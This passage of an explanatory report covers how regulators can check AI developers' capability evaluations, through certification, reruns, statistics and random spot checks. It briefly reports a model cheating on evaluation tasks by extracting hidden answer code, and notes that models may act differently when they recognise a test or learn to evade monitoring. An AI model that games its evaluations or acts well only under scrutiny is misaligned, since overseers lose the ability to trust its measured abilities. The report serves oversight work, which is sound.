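| 7.5, A.6.2.7 | Documentation | Controlled versions of the test plan and report |
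| 9.1, A.6.2.6 | Monitoring | Checks on how the model performs after release |
| A.6.2.8 | Event logs | Logs at the stages the company selects, and at least while the model is in use |
| 9.2 | Internal audit | Regular checks by the company on its own system |
| 9.3 | Management review | Senior managers considering whether the system works |

Control A.6.2.4 is the most relevant to the 200 cyber tasks, but it lets the company choose the test and doesn't specify the number of attempts, the harness or the threshold. If the company's procedure counts a crashed task as a failure, counting all 24 crashes as failures conforms to the procedure. The control on event logs requires them, at a minimum, only while a model is in use, so the company could satisfy it without logging every attempt in a test.

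Companies also have some choice over the controls. According to *ISO 42001 Annex A Controls List*, a guide by the consultancy RiskProfs, there are 38 controls, and a company selects those that apply to its risks and justifies any exclusions in a "Statement of Applicability". An AI developer would struggle to justify excluding verification and validation, but a reader should still check the statement.

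### How a company gets certified

The company first sets the scope of its management system, which might cover the whole business or a few products. It then hires a private certification body, since ISO doesn't inspect companies. The certifier's auditors read the company's documents to see whether they describe a complete system. They then visit, interview staff and examine a sample of records to see whether people follow that system.

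The auditors then classify what they found. *CEDAR-42001* (Surve, Shabtai and Elovici, 2026) splits the standard's main clauses into 159 questions and sorts the answers into conformity, opportunity for improvement, minor nonconformity and major nonconformity. In this scheme, an unmet requirement can count as major if, for example, the failure is systemic or critical to safety. In ordinary certification practice, a company must correct a major nonconformity before it can be certified.

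A certificate runs for three years, with a surveillance audit each year and a renewal audit at the end, as Salesforce's *ISO 42001:2023* describes. Surveillance audits are usually smaller than the initial certification audit.

Certifiers acknowledge the limits of sampling. EY CertifyPoint, which certified Google under a different standard, ISO 9001, warns that the certificate is "not meant to express any form of assurance on the performance" of the company, and gives its use of sampling as the reason.

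A company can also meet a requirement with a practice that is too weak for the risk. Surve and colleagues showed this with an invented fleet of driverless vehicles. About 90% of the audit answers showed conformity, but only 34% of the conforming answers reached the level the researchers classed as high assurance. These percentages don't describe real companies, but they show why a regulator would want the audit findings as well as the certificate.

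ISO/IEC 42006, which ISO (2025) published in July 2025, adds requirements for bodies that certify AI management systems to the general rules in ISO/IEC 17021-1. According to *BS ISO/IEC 42006:2025* (2025), from the British standards body BSI, these include specific criteria for the competence of the certifier's staff, because the market is new. Anthropic got its certificate six months before this standard came out. Even under the new rules, an auditor who is well qualified to judge a management system may be unable to tell whether a low score comes from a broken evaluation harness or a weak model.

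### Which developers hold one, and for what

The scope of a certificate varies a good deal between developers, and it matters most to anyone relying on the certificate for a test result.

OpenAI's *Security & privacy* gives the broadest description, saying that the company's management system covers its consumer and business "products and models", as both a producer and a provider of AI. Anthropic (2025) announced that Schellman, an accredited certifier, had certified its AI management system, and a help page lists the certificate among the credentials for its commercial products. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) reports that both companies' certificates cover model development as well as products.

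Google Cloud's *ISO/IEC 42001* lists Google Cloud Platform, Google Workspace and the Gemini app. Microsoft's *ISO/IEC 42001:2023 overview* lists Microsoft 365 Copilot and Copilot Chat, and Microsoft has separately announced certification for Azure AI Foundry Models and Security Copilot. These are all products, so a reader can't tell from Google's list whether the scope included the team that tested Gemini 3 Pro on cyber challenges. A regulator should ask for the full scope statement before relying on a certificate.

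### What it shows about the 41%

Suppose the fictional developer's scope does include its evaluation team. The team ran 40 evaluations last year, and the certifier's auditor picks four at random. The cyber evaluation has a 10% chance of being picked.

If it is, she checks that there was an approved plan, that someone with the right training ran the test, and that the result reached the person who approved the release. She can then conclude that the company has a procedure for such tests and that staff followed it in the cases she sampled. Unlike a records audit, certification gives her no reason to recount the 82 solved tasks or compare the tested checkpoint with the released one.

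An auditor may learn more about whether the company acts on its results. If the procedure says that a score above the threshold blocks a release, she can look for a case where a score exceeded the threshold and check what managers did. If the process has never stopped or delayed anything, she has reason to examine it more closely.

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) likewise says that a certificate shows that a process for handling AI risks has been documented and audited, not that any particular system is safe. *Self-Certification of High-Risk AI Systems* (2026) points out that a certificate also does not establish compliance with the EU's AI Act.

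Bodkin and colleagues object that the standard also doesn't cover whether staff understand their own work. Leading developers report that AI now writes at least three-quarters of their new code. If an AI agent wrote the scoring script for the 200 tasks and an engineer approved it without reading it, the records would show a completed review. The researchers propose "comprehension audits", in which an independent auditor picks a piece of work and the people responsible must explain it without AI assistance. If they can't, work on it stops until they can. This would be a useful addition to a process audit, because a wrong string in a scoring script is much easier to catch when someone has to explain the script line by line than when an auditor checks a signed form.

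### A standard for laboratories that test

ISO/IEC 17025 is closer than ISO/IEC 42001 to what a regulator wants from an evaluation. It covers testing and calibration laboratories, such as those that measure lead in drinking water. A national accreditation body sends assessors who know the field, and it accredits the laboratory for specific tests rather than for its work in general.

The laboratory must show that it can produce valid results. It must validate any method it develops itself, estimate the uncertainty of its measurements, and keep records detailed enough for someone to repeat the test. It must also compare its results with those of other laboratories where it can. An evaluation team that met these requirements would have had to find out, before reporting 41%, what happens when its harness loses the connection. The team could belong to the developer, since a company's own laboratory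 can qualify under the standard if it manages the risks to its impartiality.

The standard would be hard to apply to dangerous capabilities. A water laboratory can check its method on a sample with a known amount of lead, but nobody has a model whose ability to carry out cyberattacks is already known. Comparing laboratories would be easier. Five laboratories could run the same 20 tasks on the same checkpoint, and any whose score was far from the others would have to find out why. Agreement between their scores would show that they had all run the tasks competently, but not that the tasks were good. Accreditation covers a laboratory's general competence, so an accredited laboratory can still get a particular result wrong.

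### Whether similar certificates changed anything

ISO/IEC 42001 is too new for good evidence on its effects, but researchers have studied the older management standards for decades.

*Quality Management and Job Quality* (Levine and Toffel, 2010) compared ISO 9001-certified companies in California with similar uncertified ones, in a matched sample of nearly 1,000. The certified companies were much more likely to survive, and sales and employment at the survivors grew by roughly a tenth more than at the matched companies. Injury rates fell slightly, but the total cost of injuries did not. These results don't show that the certified companies' products were better or that their test reports were more accurate.

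The research on ISO 14001 is more relevant because pollution can be measured. *Covenants with Weak Swords* (Potoski and Prakash, 2005) studied more than 3,000 American facilities regulated under the Clean Air Act and found that certified ones reduced their emissions more than the others, after allowing for their earlier records. *ISO 14001 Certification and Environmental Performance in Quebec's Pulp and Paper Industry* (Barla, 2007) found little benefit. Monthly data from 37 mills showed no reduction in suspended solids or waste water volume after certification, and the change in a third measure of water pollution varied from mill to mill.

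None of these researchers could assign certificates at random. Well-run companies may be more likely to seek certification, which would make certification look more effective than it is. A certificate would then be a fair sign that a company is well run, even if getting it changed nothing. The fictional developer's certificate is therefore a modest reason to expect orderly files, but a very weak reason to believe the score.

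### The breast implants with a certified quality system

About 300,000 women received breast implants made by the French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP). EU law required PIP to have an outside body approve its quality system, and it hired the German certifier TÜV Rheinland. TÜV visited eight times between 1998 and 2008, always with notice, and maintained its approval. In March 2010, French inspectors discovered that PIP had been filling implants with industrial silicone instead of the approved kind. A French court convicted PIP's founder, Jean-Claude Mas, of fraud in 2013.

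Mas told police that he had his staff hide the evidence before TÜV's visits. But PIP had to buy the industrial silicone, and a German patient who sued TÜV argued that it would have discovered the substitution by checking delivery notes and invoices. In 2017 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that such certifiers had no general duty to make unannounced visits, examine the devices or inspect business records, although they had to act on any evidence that a device might not comply. A Paris appeal court nevertheless found TÜV negligent in 2021.

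The case shows that an audit of a quality system can miss problems when the company prepares the files and knows the date of the visit. TÜV audited the system for making implants, but its auditors did not test the implants' contents during their visits. Likewise, an auditor could approve the fictional developer's procedure for listing runs without checking the list against the finance department's payments for computing time.

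### What a certificate can save later

A company with a working management system should still be quicker to check. In a badly organised company, the auditor who traces the 82 solved tasks could spend days finding out who has the dated plan and the list of runs. NIST's list also includes controls on documenting a company's tools and computing resources. Those records would help a replication team find the right version of the harness and rebuild it.

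Later auditors may not have to repeat all the certifier's work. California's SB 813, for example, accepts earlier audit work after a gap analysis, which identifies what that work didn't cover. An auditor who has good evidence that the developer controls its documents and trains its staff can spend more time on the evaluation logs.

The company pays for the certificate, so the arrangement is attractive to a regulator with a small budget. But the savings depend on the certificate's scope. If the fictional developer certified only the products it sells to businesses, the auditor would find well-organized records for those products but might still have to search for the logs of the 200 tasks.

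## How to rerun an evaluation and read a different result

Someone has to rerun the 24 crashed tasks to find out how the fictional developer's model would have done on them. Suppose a regulator gets access to the model, by law or by agreement, and assigns a tester to rerun the cyber evaluation that the developer scored at 82 of 200 (41%). The tester has to get the right model, decide whose test to use, write down the rules, and run the tasks more than once. Then she compares the scores and asks the developer to explain any gap.

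### Getting the right model

If the tester has the weights, she can compare hashes, as a records auditor would. If she only has an API, she has to trust the developer about which model is answering, though she can make a rough check with public benchmarks. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* describes such a check on DeepSeek-V3.2, a Chinese model that Epoch ran on another company's servers to protect its own data. The model did equally well on public benchmarks there and on DeepSeek's own service. This comparison would reveal a much weaker substitute, but probably not a checkpoint a few weeks older.

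To find out what the model can do, the tester also needs a version that doesn't refuse. AISI asks developers for a "helpful only" version alongside the one they plan to release, the ability to switch off safeguards, and access to fine-tuning. METR (2026) got the final checkpoint, a "railfree" version, and the model's raw reasoning when it tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. If the developer tested a version that refuses and the regulator tests one that doesn't, refusals alone could explain a gap between their scores. We assume here that both used the version without refusals.

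### Whose test to use

A replication is useful for checking the developer's counting or equipment, and a fresh test is useful for checking its tasks or elicitation. According to the Frontier Model Forum, testers usually replicate only the results that are surprising, critical to safety or close to a threshold. The fictional result qualifies because the crashes could have kept it below 50%.

The tester therefore starts with a replication, installing the developer's harness on the regulator's computers. If she also used her own tasks and a bigger computing budget, she wouldn't know which change had affected the score. She can run a fresh test afterwards.

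### Rules to fix before the first run

The tester needs a dated plan for the same reason the developer does. AISI documents, reviews and approves its experiments, and drafts its reports, before it starts work on a new model. It doesn't fix the final prompts in advance because staff have to tune them to the model. They tune the prompts on different tasks from the ones AISI scores.

The plan should say how to handle failed requests. Many requests failed when Epoch AI tested Gemini 3 Pro, so it retried each one at least 10 times and marked the answer wrong if it still failed. The model lost up to 10 of 290 problems this way, or about 3 percentage points. The plan should also set the computing budget. In November 2025, Epoch raised its limit on the amount of text per problem tenfold because models were increasingly reaching it.

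Finally, the tester should decide how close the two scores must be to count as a match. If she chooses five points, the whole margin of error around the difference must fall within five points of zero. A statistically insignificant difference isn't enough, because differences in a small rerun are rarely significant. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) uses limits of this kind, and also compares two samples from the same model to see how much results vary when nothing has changed. The tester can make the same comparison by running her replication twice.

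### Why one run isn't enough

Runs with identical settings give different scores. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) tested three coding models with two harnesses and two temperature settings. (Temperature controls how random the model's word choices are.) They ran each of the 12 combinations 10 times on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified. Within each combination, the best and worst runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points. Two runs often diverged within the first few percent of the text, and the model then tried a different solution in each.

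Scores still varied when the temperature was set to zero, which in theory makes the model give the same answer every time. The variation came from rounding and the way servers process requests in batches. A temperature of zero can also make a model look weaker than it is. One of the three, DeepSWE-preview, averaged 31.4% at its recommended temperature and 20.4% at zero with the same harness. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, advises testers not to change the temperature and to average several answers instead.

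The number of runs needed depends on the size of the gap the tester wants to detect. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) cites a calculation that detecting a 2-point improvement on SWE-bench Verified takes about nine runs, and detecting a 1-point improvement takes about 36.

The tester should rerun failed tasks as well as solved ones. In *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026), one model solved 24 of 87 tasks at least once in five runs but only 12 every time, so some successes in any single run are due to luck. If she reran only the developer's 82 solved tasks, the model would probably solve fewer than 82, even if the developer had done everything right.

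### Reading 54% against 41%

In her first run, the model solves 108 of the 200 tasks, or 54%. We first treat the two results as if they came from separate samples of similar tasks. The standard error of a score, which measures how much it would typically vary by chance, is

√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*),

where *p* is the score and *n* is the number of tasks. Both scores have a standard error of about 3.5 points. For the difference between them, it is √(3.5² + 3.5²), or about 5 points. The gap of 13 points is more than two and a half times that, and chance alone would produce one so large less than 1% of the time. The results therefore differ.

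The model's true success rate might not be over the threshold. The 95% interval around its score extends 1.96 standard errors either way, from about 47% to 61%. A model with a true success rate of 50% would solve 108 or more tasks about one time in seven.

Repeated runs might settle the matter, depending on what the 50% threshold refers to. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) separates the noise in a model's answers from the noise in the choice of questions. Averaging over more runs reduces only the first. If the developer's policy means 100 of these 200 tasks, the choice of tasks doesn't matter, and five runs might be enough. With a standard deviation of 2.5 points between single runs, which is plausible for a test of this size, an average that stayed at 54% over five runs would have an interval of about 52% to 56%, which is above the threshold. But if the 50% stands for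 a general ability to carry out such attacks, the 200 tasks are only a sample of possible tasks, and the margin of error stays wide however often she runs them.

Even these intervals may be too narrow. If the developer built the test from 40 practice systems with five tasks on each, a model that got into one system would probably solve several of its tasks, so the 200 results would contain less information than 200 independent ones. On one reading test with many questions about each passage, Miller found that accounting for this grouping tripled the standard error.

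### Pairing the tasks

The tester ran the same 200 tasks as the developer, so she can compare the results task by task.

| | Solved in rerun | Failed in rerun | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solved in developer's run | 73 | 9 | 82 |
| Failed in developer's run | 35 | 83 | 118 |
| Total | 108 | 92 | 200 |

Some tasks are easy and others hard for both runs, and the unpaired calculation counts this as noise. The paired one removes much of it by looking at the difference on each task. With *b* tasks solved only by the developer and *c* solved only in the rerun, the standard error of the gap is

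√(*b* + *c* − (*c* − *b*)²/*n*) / *n*,

or about 3.2 points instead of 5. The interval for the gap shrinks from 3–23 points to 7–19.

Some of the 44 changed results are ordinary variation. In *WatchPoint* (2026), 11.5% of results changed between two runs of one model on the same coding tasks at temperature zero, and 12.7% changed for another model. On 200 tasks, that would be about 24 changes, split roughly evenly between the two directions, whereas here 35 went one way and nine went the other.

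The tester can now look at which tasks changed. Of the 35 solved only in the rerun, 16 are among the 24 that crashed in the developer's run. On the other 176 tasks, the model solved 92 in the rerun and 82 in the developer's run. This 5.7-point gap has an interval from about 0 to 12, so chance is a barely plausible explanation. The crashes account for most of the original gap, but adding those 16 successes to the developer's 82 gives 98, two short of the threshold.

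To detect a true gap of 5 points, she would need a much larger test. Miller gives a formula for the number of tasks. For unpaired scores near 50%, with one attempt at each task, it comes to

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.25 + 0.25) / 0.05² ≈ 1,570

tasks on each side. The 1.96 allows a 5% risk of a false alarm, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting the gap if it is real. With 200 tasks on each side, the smallest gap she could detect this reliably is 14 points. If she pairs the tasks, and about as many results change as in the table, she needs about 680 tasks to detect a 5-point gap.

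Averaging helps further, as Wang calculated for HumanEval, a programming test with 164 questions. Two typical models had to differ by 11 points for an unpaired comparison to be statistically significant. Pairing or averaging alone reduced this to 8 points, and doing both reduced it to between 2 and 4. A regulator should therefore ask the developer for its result on every task, which takes almost no effort to provide.

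### Asking the developer to explain

The tester tells the developer how far apart their results are and shares her settings. A good explanation is one she can test. If the developer blames the dropped connections, it can repair its own equipment and repeat the 24 tasks while she watches. If it blames a software version or a time limit, she can change that one setting and run the tasks again. She should keep any explanation she can't test separate from her findings.

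She should also talk to the developer's engineers before she starts. AISI wants regular technical discussions before and during a test, covering the developer's elicitation methods and results. These discussions make the rerun somewhat less independent, but without them she may underestimate the model because she doesn't know how to use it.

### When an independent rerun matched

OpenAI reported a score of 60.7% on SWE-bench Verified for gpt-oss-20b, the smaller of the two gpt-oss models. It described the harness only briefly, saying that it included a terminal tool "similar to the Codex CLI", OpenAI's coding program. The benchmark doesn't supply the missing details, because the original SWE-bench paper specifies no agent harness, as *What Twelve LLM Agent Benchmark Papers Disclose About Themselves* (2026) points out.

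Outsiders using a standard harness got much worse results than OpenAI did. The larger model, gpt-oss-120b, scored 26% on the public leaderboard, against 62.4% in OpenAI's report. *In harmony with gpt-oss* (Mavrin, 2026) reports that, in the logs, the larger model tried 860 times to use a file-editing tool that the harness didn't have. Mavrin prompted the smaller model without listing any tools, noted which ones it tried to use, and built a harness with those tools and the message format the model was trained on.

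With this harness the small model scored 60.4%, with a 95% interval from 56.2% to 64.8%. It scored 53.3% at a lower reasoning setting, where OpenAI reported 53.2%, and 91.7% on a mathematics test with tools, where OpenAI reported 90.4%. Mavrin counted one attempt per task and let the model work with about 131,000 tokens (word fragments) at a time. For the 60.4% result, he restarted any run that exceeded this limit until the model gave a final answer, which may have raised the score a little. He also knew which scores he was trying to reach. Still, three close matches make it unlikely that OpenAI miscounted or invented its results.

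A regulator who had used only the standard harness might have concluded that OpenAI had exaggerated. *ReCUBE* (2026) reports that gpt-oss-20b made about 25 format errors per task in such a harness, so a low score there is weak evidence about how well it can code.

### When nobody outside could explain the gap

In December 2024 OpenAI announced that its o3 model had solved more than 25% of FrontierMath. Crouse (2025), in *OpenAI’s o3*, reported that Epoch AI got about 10% the following April. The two tests differed in several ways:

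- OpenAI had tested a version from before the release. The ARC Prize Foundation, which had also tested that version, called the released o3 "a different model", as BusinessGhana reported.
- OpenAI's chief research officer had attributed the higher score to "aggressive test-time compute settings", according to Dataconomy (2025).
- OpenAI may have used a more powerful harness, as Epoch AI suggested.
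- OpenAI's result may have come from an older set of 180 problems, while Epoch used 290.

OpenAI had also published a lower score in December that matched Epoch's, so it hadn't hidden the weaker result. But Elliot Glazer, Epoch's lead mathematician, wrote that he didn't know what the higher scores meant and was fairly sure the public couldn't get that performance from the model. Candid.Technology reported that an OpenAI employee said the company had made the released version cheaper to run and more useful. That may be true, but outsiders couldn't test how much of the 15-point gap it explained. A regulator with access to the December version could have found out by running it on Epoch's settings.

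### When the harness changed the score

In September 2026, the ARC Prize Foundation published scores for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra under two harnesses on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar games whose rules the player has to work out. With the Standard harness, the model keeps only the notes it chooses to carry forward. With the Provider Adapter harness, the software also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations, using features that OpenAI designed. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the scores and costs at six reasoning settings, three of which are shown here.

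| Reasoning setting | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% ($26,098) | 98.6% ($17,332) |
| High | 54.8% ($40,705) | 99.9% ($18,817) |
| None | 35.2% ($49,791) | 96.7% ($23,457) |

The choice of harness mattered more than the amount of reasoning, and the higher scores cost less. OpenAI used the 99.9% in its announcement. Many people then compared it with 7.8% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, but Sol's score came from the Standard harness, according to TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model*. The comparable figure for Astra is 62.7%.

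Both scores are useful. The score from the standard harness is fairer for comparing models from different companies. A regulator who wants to know what a model can do should give more weight to the other score, especially if customers can use the same features.

### When the scoring rule changed the score

METR measures a model's "50% time horizon", which is how long a person takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, METR gave GPT-5.6 Sol more than 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day.

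The model often cheated, for instance by extracting hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR normally counts cheating attempts as failures, which gave a horizon of 11.3 hours (95% interval: 5 to 40 hours). Counting them as successes gave more than 270 hours, and leaving them out gave 71 hours (interval: 13 to 11,400 hours). METR didn't regard any of these as a robust measurement.

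A regulator and a developer could agree on everything this model did and still report scores that differ by a factor of more than 20 if they score cheating differently. The tester's plan must therefore define cheating and specify how to score it. If cheating is common, the tester should publish the result under each scoring rule.

METR still concluded, based partly on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared, that the model's software and research abilities were not far ahead of its rivals'. When an outside test gives no clear answer, the tester may end up relying on the developer's own numbers again.

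### What a match or a gap proves

A rerun score of about 41% would have been good evidence that the developer had described its method accurately and counted correctly. But both scores could still have been too low, because a replication repeats any faults in the original method.

If the regulator's score differs from the developer's, something differed between the two tests, and it may have been an innocent setting. A higher score deserves more weight than a lower one. Once she has ruled out cheating and scoring errors, a higher score shows that the developer's report understated the model's ability. A lower score may only mean that she was worse at getting the model to perform, as were the outsiders who tested gpt-oss with the wrong tools. If the ability is dangerous, she should not take reassurance from a lower score until she has tried the developer's harness.

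### What a rerun cannot reach

A rerun can't reveal runs that the developer left out. To find those, the tester needs the company's payment or computing records.

A rerun also covers only the model that the developer hands over. The company's own engineers may use a stronger one that it has no plans to sell, and the 108 successes aren't evidence about that model. METR adds that testing before release can't establish whether a company's training is teaching its models to evade its monitoring. Finding that out requires deep access to the company's internal systems. A model may also behave differently when it recognises a test.

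Nor can the tester learn from her score why the company released the model. For that she would need the release memo.

### Proving which model produced a score

Sometimes the developer and the tester won't share the model and the test tasks with each other. In that case, *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) proposes running the test in a trusted execution environment, a sealed part of a computer whose memory even the machine's owner can't read.

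The developer uploads its encrypted model, and the tester uploads her encrypted tasks and test code. The sealed environment computes a hash of each and runs the test. It then uses a secret key in the hardware to sign a record that ties the hashes to the score, and publishes the record in a public log. Customers could later check that the model answering them is the one in the log. This would have shown from the start that the o3 on sale was not the version OpenAI had tested in December.

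The researchers' prototype worked, but only on a small scale. They used an 8-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3.1, compressed to fit into the available memory, and gave it 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks. It scored 51.4% on a general-knowledge test, while a less compressed version on a graphics processor (GPU), the usual hardware for AI, scored 58.9%.

Running the model in the sealed environment cost $5.80 per 100,000 tokens, compared with $2.61 on an ordinary processor without the seal and $0.12 on the GPU. It was about 110 times slower than the GPU. If each of the 200 cyber tasks needed 100,000 tokens of output, one sealed machine would take about four months to finish the test, while the GPU would take a little over a day. Schnabl and colleagues expect that GPUs with built-in sealing could bring the extra cost down to about five times. But the GPUs they considered couldn't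 yet share one sealed model between them, which the largest models would need.

Everyone also has to trust the company that makes the sealed hardware, and researchers have found ways to attack such systems. Zero-knowledge proofs would avoid that problem. These mathematical proofs let others verify, without seeing the model, that someone ran a computation correctly. But the paper describes a system based on them as "orders of magnitude slower".

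With either method, the tester would know which model, code and tasks produced the score, but not whether the tasks were sound, the harness suited the model, or the developer had got a different score on tests outside the sealed environment. A regulator who can compare hashes on the developer's premises has little need for either method today.

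## How many results to spot-check, and what that deters

Rerunning one evaluation properly can take several runs of 200 tasks, so a regulator can't do it for every result. Suppose ten developers each release two models a year and report ten results for each model. The regulator then receives 200 results a year, including the fictional developer's 41%, and must decide how many to spot-check and which ones. Its choice also affects what companies report, because a company that expects a check has less reason to cheat.

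### The sampling rule from nuclear safeguards

Nuclear inspectors have a similar problem. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks whether countries have diverted material from the stocks they declare, but its inspectors can't measure every container. To choose the size of a random sample, they use the formula

*n* = *N*(1 − β^(1/*d*)),

where *n* is the number of results to check, *N* is the number reported, *d* is the number that are false, and β is the accepted chance of missing them all. A random sample leaves out any particular result with probability 1 − *n*/*N*, so it leaves out all *d* false ones with a probability of roughly (1 − *n*/*N*)^*d*. Setting this equal to β and solving for *n* gives the formula. It approximates an exact calculation, as Krieger and Burr explain in *Comparison of an Exact to an Approximate Sample Size Calculation*, but the difference is often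 small.

The table shows how many of the 200 results the regulator must check to have a 95% chance of finding at least one false result.

| False results among the 200 | Checks needed |
|---|---|
| 1 | 190 |
| 2 | 155 |
| 5 | 90 |
| 10 | 52 |
| 20 | 28 |

A regulator that wants to be confident of catching a single false result must therefore check nearly everything. The IAEA has a slightly easier task because it looks for losses large enough to matter. *Multi-stratum Detection Probability Calculations for IAEA Safeguards* (Bevill, Krieger and colleagues, 2021) describes the usual goal as detecting the diversion of one "significant quantity", roughly enough material for a bomb. In the paper's example of an enrichment plant, no single cylinder of enriched uranium holds that much, so a cheat would have to take material from at least two.

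The same reasoning works inside one evaluation. The fictional developer reported 118 failed tasks. To hide a true score of 100, it would have had to record 18 successes as failures. An auditor who checks about 18 of the 118 at random has a 95% chance of finding at least one of the false failures. If the developer had reported 97 solved tasks, it would have needed only three false failures to hide a score of 100, and the auditor would have to check about 65 of the 103 reported failures for the same chance of finding one.

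The formula assumes that the checker recognises every false result she examines. If she recognises only 80% of them, she needs about 65 checks instead of 52 to have the same chance of finding at least one of ten false results. If only one result is false, she has an 80% chance of finding it even if she checks all 200.

Bevill and colleagues take this into account. A cheat can falsify a few items by a lot and hope the inspectors don't pick them, or falsify many by a little and hope the measurements are too rough to show it. The IAEA assumes the cheat will falsify whichever number of items gives the lowest chance of detection. It also combines cheap measurements with precise ones. In the enrichment example, inspectors measure 25 of the 500 cylinders of enriched uranium with a rough method, 12 with a better one and seven with a very precise one. An AI regulator could likewise read the logs of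 many results and rerun only a few.

### Which results to pick

A regulator can improve its chances of finding false results by checking where they are most likely. If the threshold is 50%, a company whose model scored 3% has little reason to lie, and one that wanted to report a true 50% as 3% would have to falsify the results of many tasks. But altering a few results can be enough to bring a score just below the threshold and spare the company expensive safeguards. An honest mistake is also most likely to change the decision when the reported score is just below the threshold. The regulator should therefore start with results like the fictional 41%, and certainly check a 48%.

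But if companies learn that the regulator checks only scores between 40% and 50%, a dishonest one can avoid a check by reporting 38%. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (2026) recommends combining threshold-triggered audits with random ones, because AI agents might otherwise learn to behave well only when they expect scrutiny. The regulator can also vary the width of the band from year to year without notice. *When Firms Learn to Game the Rules* (2026) simulates five regulatory regimes, one of which similarly randomises audit margins.

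Random checks also show how common false results are, which targeted checks can't do because they start with the most suspicious cases. But the regulator would need a fair number of random checks, because even if 20 found nothing wrong, 25 of the 200 results could still be false.

### When misreporting stops paying

A company that cares only about money will misreport if it expects to gain more than it loses. If *G* is the gain, *F* the fine and *p* the chance that the regulator detects the false report, misreporting stops paying when

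*p* × *F* > *G*.

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* gives a similar rule for companies deciding whether to comply with data protection law. The rule counts both the fine and the company's other losses from being caught.

Suppose a developer with a turnover of $40 billion faces a fine of 3%, the percentage in the EU's AI Act, or $1.2 billion. If a false report gains the company $100 million, perhaps by letting it skip safeguards and release a model earlier, the chance of detection must exceed 100/1,200, or about 8%, for the expected fine to outweigh the gain.

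Deterring false results therefore takes far fewer checks than reliably finding them. If one of the 200 results is false, the regulator must check 190 at random to have a 95% chance of finding it, but only 17 to raise that chance above the 8.3% needed for deterrence. If the checkers recognise only half of the false results they examine, deterrence takes 34 checks.

The risk of being caught also grows over time if later audits can still check a false result. In an example from *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, an auditor examines eight of a company's 20 controls each year and recognises a fault 80% of the time. Her chance of catching a particular faulty control is 32% in one audit and 69% over three years. An AI regulator would benefit in the same way only if developers kept their logs and old checkpoints. Even then, a fine three years later may not deter a company that wants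 to release its model now.

The 8% figure assumes the maximum fine of 3%. If the company expected to pay only $120 million, the chance of detection would have to exceed 83% to deter it. If an early release were worth $2 billion, the company would come out ahead even if the regulator always caught it and imposed the maximum fine.

The calculation also assumes that detection always leads to a fine, but a gap between two scores can have an innocent cause, such as a different harness. A regulator that detects 10% of false reports but can prove only half of those cases creates a 5% risk of a fine. However, the company may fear losing customers or having to withdraw the model more than it fears the fine. The company also doesn't decide as one person, and an engineer who wants the launch to go ahead won't personally pay the $1.2 billion.

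Fines do little to deter mistakes that a company doesn't know it has made. Spot checks can still find them, and a few checks are enough if a single fault has affected many results. For example, if a faulty harness has spoiled 60 of the 200 results, about ten random checks will probably include at least one of them.

### Why the selection should be unpredictable

Game theorists study this kind of conflict as an "inspection game", in which an inspector with limited resources faces someone who may want to break the rules. *Inspection games* (Avenhaus, Von Stengel and Zamir, 2002) covers models for nuclear accounting and for verifying reported data.

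In a simple version, the regulator either checks a result or doesn't, and the company either reports honestly or cheats. If the regulator never checks, the company cheats. If it always checks, the company reports honestly, and the regulator starts to think it is wasting money. But if the regulator then stops checking, the company can cheat again. In the only stable outcome, both sides act partly at random.

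With the figures above, the company is indifferent between honesty and cheating when the regulator catches 8.3% of false reports. Suppose a check costs $200,000, always reveals a false result, and is worth $10 million to the public when it does. Checks then break even when 2% of results are false. In equilibrium, where neither side can do better by changing its own behaviour, the regulator checks 8.3% of results and the company falsifies 2%.

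Suppose the legislature doubles the fine to $2.4 billion. The regulator then needs to check only 4.2% of results to keep the company indifferent, but the company still falsifies 2%, because that figure depends only on the regulator's costs and benefits. *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (2026) applies this "paradox of penalties" to an AI system that solves problems and another that audits it. Researchers have debated how well the paradox holds when the game is repeated or has many players, so it is a poor reason to keep fines low. But it shows that a regulator can lose the deterrent benefit of a larger fine by checking less.

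The regulator can escape the paradox by committing in advance to a rate of checking, which Avenhaus and colleagues call leadership. If it promises to check 10% of results and companies believe it, honesty is their better choice in this example. The regulator must then keep checking even when it finds nothing. A legislature could make the promise credible by writing a minimum rate into law and funding the checks. The regulator should publish the rate but not which results it will check, and it can choose those by lot after the reports arrive.

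### Retaken pollution readings in Gujarat

The best experimental evidence comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, where plants with a high potential to pollute must submit an independent audit every year. The auditors visit three times a year to measure air and water pollution, and the plants normally choose and pay them. Before the experiment, plants, auditors and the regulator all agreed that the reports were unreliable. Auditors often charged less than the measurements would have cost.

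Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator to change the system for about half of 473 plants, chosen at random, for two years. The other plants continued as before. For the treated plants, the researchers

- assigned the auditors at random
- paid them a flat fee from a central pool, which covered the typical cost of an honest audit
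- sent engineers from independent colleges to retake 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks
- paid accurate auditors more than inaccurate ones in the second year.

The auditors knew about the 20% rate, but the engineers didn't announce their visits. Near the end of the second year, engineers also retook readings at some of the untreated plants. The auditors there didn't know this might happen, so the researchers could see how accurate the ordinary system was.

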